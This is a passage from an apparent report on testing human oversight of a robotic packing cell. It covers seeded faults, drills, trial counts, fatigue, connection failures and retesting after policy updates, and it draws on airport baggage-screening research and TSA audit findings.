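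A seeded fault that looks artificial can reveal to operators that they are being tested. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 false threat images. They judged that about a third were badly placed or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Operators would recognise a seeded robot fault just as easily if the arm jerked in a scripted way before each one.

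The seeded faults also need variety. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a rare T or a rare O. When extra trials with known targets used only one of these letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A site that seeds only dropped bottles should therefore not expect its packers to get better at spotting wrong bottles.

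For the packing cell, a workable procedure would be:

1. Collect real failures from the cell's records and grade them by how hard they are to notice.
2. Write down the pass mark, the time limit and the reasons for discarding a trial.
3. Tell all staff that drills happen, but not when.
4. Let software choose one tote per packer per shift at random, without telling the shift leader.
5. Record when the fault began, when the packer acted and what the arm did next.
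6. Tell the packer afterwards that it was a drill, and check the tote for real faults too.

If four packers share ten real wrong items per shift, each already sees two or three, so one more doesn't make wrong items much more common. The last step matters because, as Buser and colleagues note, screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contained no test image.

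### Several robots at once

If all twelve arms stall together and each takes a minute to fix, the helper will fix only five within the five-minute limit. The form therefore needs a separate entry for shared failures, requiring the helper to recognise the common cause within, say, two minutes, stop new work and restore the previous policy.

Testers can stage this by sending all twelve arms an item they can't grip. The drill counts as one trial, not twelve, because all the results depend on whether one person spots the pattern. In a harder version, all the arms pack the wrong brand without stalling. Each of the four packers may see only a couple of mistakes, so this version tests whether anyone combines their reports.

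During these drills, testers should also trigger a protective stop and place a wrong item in a tote. A helper who copes well with many arms stalling at once may still miss an unrelated call, and packers may stop checking their totes while they watch the stalled arms.

### A bad connection

The remote helper has to repeat the stall test with added delay, lost data and low bandwidth, and each condition needs its own pass mark. If the helper solves 98% of stalls on a good connection and 60% on a bad one, and the connection is bad 5% of the time, the overall rate is 96%. That is well above the requirement, even though the helper fails to meet it whenever the connection is bad.

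One particularly useful test is to freeze the helper's video and then move the bottle. The site passes if the screen shows a warning that the picture is old or the helper declines to act, and fails if the helper sends the arm to where the bottle used to be.

Testers should also cut the connection while a remote operator is controlling the arm, then restore it. They should check that the arm stops in time, keeps hold of its load and doesn't carry out old commands, and that the emergency stop beside it still works.

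### The end of a shift

Most of the evidence from airports on tiredness concerns the first hour of screening. The EU limits continuous screening of cabin bags to 20 minutes. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested that limit in a laboratory, where screeners kept up their performance for a full hour with or without breaks. In a four-month field study at an airport, with sessions of up to 60 minutes, screeners found fewer threats over time only when they had to examine many images per minute. CASRA (2018), a research centre for aviation security, describes another airport study in which detection under a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster.

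These findings suggest that the workload during the test matters as much as the hour, since a quiet last hour could hide a packer's fatigue. Testers should spread seeded faults over the whole shift, make sure enough fall in busy periods during the last hour, and report those results separately. They should do the same on night shifts. None of these studies shows how a packer performs after seven hours, so the site has to measure that.

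### After a policy update

Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat its tests and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger one. For a robot cell, it makes sense to decide by what the change could affect:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New policy weights | Instruction tests, seeded faults, stall rate, mass stall |
| New monitor or alarm threshold | Seeded faults, false-alarm count |
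| Heavier items, new gripper or higher speed limit | Stop timing, load retention |
| Fewer packers or more arms per helper | Seeded faults at the new workload, mass stall |
| New network or control room | Bad-connection tests |

Testers don't need to repeat all 300 timed stops for a new policy if the safety controller, speed limit and loads are unchanged. A few stops are enough to confirm that nobody changed the settings when updating the software. This is a practical advantage of keeping the safety controller separate.

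The instruction tests come first because they need no supervisors. After every update, the site can use simulation to rerun a combinatorial suite like the one Darwish and colleagues built. It can then install the new policy on one arm before the other eleven, so that a bad update doesn't stall the whole cell.

The site also has to repeat the human tests, because packers learn how a particular policy fails. If the old version dropped bottles and the new one picks the wrong ones, packers may keep looking for drops. The helper's workload can change too. If stalls became 40% more frequent, as failures did when training made the phone-packaging policy worse, the helper would get 0.56 calls a minute. The share of calls unfinished after five minutes would rise from 5% to 11%, and the site would no longer meet its 90% requirement.

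A round of seeded faults in this cell takes about a week. A company that updates its policy every month can repeat the round for each update, but one that updates weekly would not finish testing each version before the next arrived. It would have to update less often or rely on protection that doesn't depend on how the policy fails.

### Measuring what the person adds

*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To show this, a test has to compare the likelihood and severity of harm when the robot cell has only its automatic protection with those when a person also oversees it.

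Suppose a scale under each tote catches 80% of wrong items by their weight, and packers working without a scale catch 70%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 94%. But packers who trust the scale may look less carefully, so in a test with 200 seeded faults, the two together might catch only 86%. A manager who saw only that figure might credit the packers with most of the catches, although the scale alone would have caught about 80%.

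Comparing 200 trials with packers to another 200 without them would give a difference of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13. That is too imprecise to show that the packers helped. Since packers don't affect what the scale detects, testers can get a more useful estimate by looking only at the faults it missed. In the 200 trials with packers, the scale missed 40 faults and the packers caught 12 of them, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 47%. The packers therefore help, but they still miss most of the faults that the scale misses.

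This shortcut doesn't work for the remote helper, whose actions change what the robot does next. Some stalled arms would have recovered without help. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by recording where each participant told the tunnel robot to go, then running the simulation with and without that instruction. On a real site, software could delay the call for help by a few minutes on a random sample of harmless stalls to see how many clear by themselves.

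The comparison should include the harm and work that people add, such as good totes they held back or bottles they knocked over. Two cells can reach the same result with very different amounts of human effort. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two software agents whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's work and 29.6% of the other's.

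### How many trials are enough

Suppose a packer catches exactly 95% of wrong items. The chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If the packers catch all 59 seeded faults, the site can therefore claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95%. In general, with no misses, the number of trials needed is

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required success), rounded up

For 99% success, this gives 299. A site can also allow a few misses if it runs more trials:

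| Required success, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |
| 95% | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
| 99% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |

The site has to choose the number of trials and permitted misses in advance. If it repeats a 59-trial test that allows no misses until it passes, packers who catch only 95% have a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts. Packers who catch 97% would fail the same test about five times in six, so one miss doesn't prove that packers catch less than 95%. A longer test that allows some misses would fail fewer good packers.

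All these numbers assume independent trials. Repeated trials on one packer aren't independent, because someone who overlooks one wrong bottle is more likely than a colleague to overlook the next. If all 59 trials tested a single packer with excellent eyesight, that packer could pass every one, and the result would be almost no evidence of how well the other packers would do.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 airport screeners. With about 100 images per screener, scores had a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and 30% was chance. This implies that, for judging screeners in general, 100 trials on one screener provide only about as much information as one trial on each of 31 screeners. Even unlimited trials on one screener would provide only about as much as one trial on each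 of 44.

If packers differ as much as those screeners do, a site with twelve packers across three shifts needs six trials each, 72 in total, to match 59 independent ones. At one drill per packer per shift, that takes six working days. Airport screeners all have to pass the same certification, so packers may well differ more. If results from the same packer were about four times as strongly correlated, each packer would need nine trials.

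Repeating the same fault has a similar effect. Fifty-nine trials with one brand of bottle mostly show that packers can spot that brand.

Six or nine trials are far too few to judge an individual packer. Buser and colleagues note that a score with consequences for the person needs a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. Across the four years of data, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481. Missing one seeded bottle would reflect bad luck as much as poor work, so it would not be a fair reason to discipline a packer.

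No such trial can demonstrate failure rates as low as those engineers require of safety controllers. Performance level d, for example, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a stop function meets this level would take about three million hours without a failure. If the stop were needed once an hour and a person had to provide it, that person would have to miss fewer than one call in a million, and a test would need three million calls in a row without a miss. At one call a minute, the test would take 25 years of full-time work, and the person's eyesight and attention would change long before it ended.

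Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware, but no comparable data exist for a packer's attention. A human trial can support a claim of 95% or perhaps 99% reliability, which may be enough for catching wrong items but not for stopping an arm moving towards someone's head.

### Whether people do better because of the test

The earlier objection that supervisors do better when they expect a test is partly right. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, adding trials with known targets raised detection of the rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. They attribute the improvement to people believing that targets had become more common.

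The best evidence on badly concealed tests comes from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening and sends undercover testers through its own checkpoints. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, compares tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by a headquarters team. The local checkpoint tests recorded higher detection rates in three successive half-years. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff recognised the tests because every tester carried the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. GAO also reports that earlier work by an independent contractor indicated that the agency's own tests probably overstated performance.

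Better-concealed tests don't inflate people's scores in this way. In 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. In one, an alarm went off and a screener searched the tester, but missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later, Fortune (2017) cited a source who put the failure rate in another round "in the ballpark" of 80%. Both figures come from unnamed people rather than published results. However, DHS OIG (2015), the inspector general responsible for the agency, publicly called the results of its own tests at eight airports disappointing and troubling. Its testers were auditors without special training.

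Frequent tests can be informative even when people know about them. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that software was testing them with projected images throughout their working lives. In 1,184 undercover tests, they found 79% of the real prohibited items, a lower rate than for the projected images, so the everyday scores somewhat overstated their performance. But screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the undercover tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the everyday tests had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

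The difficulty of the items also had a large effect. According to the same statistical model, screeners who would find 90% of the easiest items would find only about 52% of the hardest. This makes detection rates from different airports hard to compare, and would let a warehouse raise its score just by seeding easier faults.

A warehouse can use both kinds of test. Routine seeded faults give enough trials, and if they never stop, the extra alertness they produce becomes part of normal supervision. An outside team can then run a smaller number of unannounced drills to check how far the routine scores overstate performance. The TSA's headquarters testers follow some practices that would work in a warehouse:

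- tell the site's manager only just before the drill
- test several areas at the same time and then leave, because word spreads
- discard results from anyone who has already seen the same test item
- report the result with its confidence interval

Some of these practices come from a second headquarters team, whose results the auditors judged to be good. Doubt remains about hazards that are too dangerous to stage. Nobody can run an unannounced drill in which an arm lunges at a worker, so tests of reactions to such a hazard will always be more artificial.

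### What counts as failure

For this cell, any of the following should count as a failed trial:

- an arm that takes longer than half a second to stop, or drops its load
- a seeded item that leaves in a tote, even if the barcode reader then catches it
- a correct response that comes after the time limit
- a packer who notices the fault but asks permission before acting
- an intervention that makes things worse
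- an alarm or video feed that doesn't reach the person
- a remote helper who manages to cancel a protective stop
- a trial with missing data, unless a rule written beforehand excludes it

If the robot corrects its own mistake before anyone acts, the trial counts as a success for the robot, not the supervisor. A site also needs an upper limit on needless stops, since a packer could catch every wrong item by holding every tote.

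After a failure, somebody has to find the cause, and the form they use should include causes that aren't a person's fault. The TSA's tool offered testers three explanations: the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or didn't treat the procedure as important. Testers who had recorded failures told GAO they chose one of these by default after ruling out the other two. In a warehouse, the cause may just as well be a frozen screen, a button out of reach or a quota that leaves no time to look.

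A failed test achieves little unless someone has to act on it. In 2015, the TSA set up a process for fixing weaknesses throughout the agency. By September 2018, its inspectors had submitted nine, and the agency had formally resolved none. It took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible for some of them. Each failure in the robot cell should therefore have a named owner and a deadline, and a serious one should stop the affected arms until the owner has fixed it and repeated the test.

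### Records to keep in service

Tests cover a few weeks, so records from daily work have to show whether the results still hold. For every intervention, real or seeded, the site should store:

- when the fault began, when the alarm sounded, when the person acted and when the robot responded
- the policy version and the monitor's settings
- how many robots the person was supervising, and how long they had been at work
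- the type of intervention, such as a stop, a correction or a restart
- a short video from before and after the event
- whether harm had already happened

The site also needs to record total picks and working hours, because a count of 50 interventions is hard to interpret without them. Stalls happen 24 times an hour in this cell, so the site can use ordinary records, without seeding any stalls, to check whether the helper meets the five-minute limit. To find wrong items that packers miss, the site has to rely on customer complaints and random checks of sealed totes, which will reveal only some of the errors.

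The software should collect these records automatically. GAO (2016) found that airports had failed to send their threat image results to the national database in every year it examined, partly because the software couldn't upload them automatically. Someone also has to read the records. The law firm DLA Piper describes a checklist on automated decisions from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026). The checklist covers logs, performance indicators and an analysis of causes after failures, and it calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk is higher. For the robot cell, that could mean reviewing every near miss involving a person the same day, wrong items weekly and stalls monthly.
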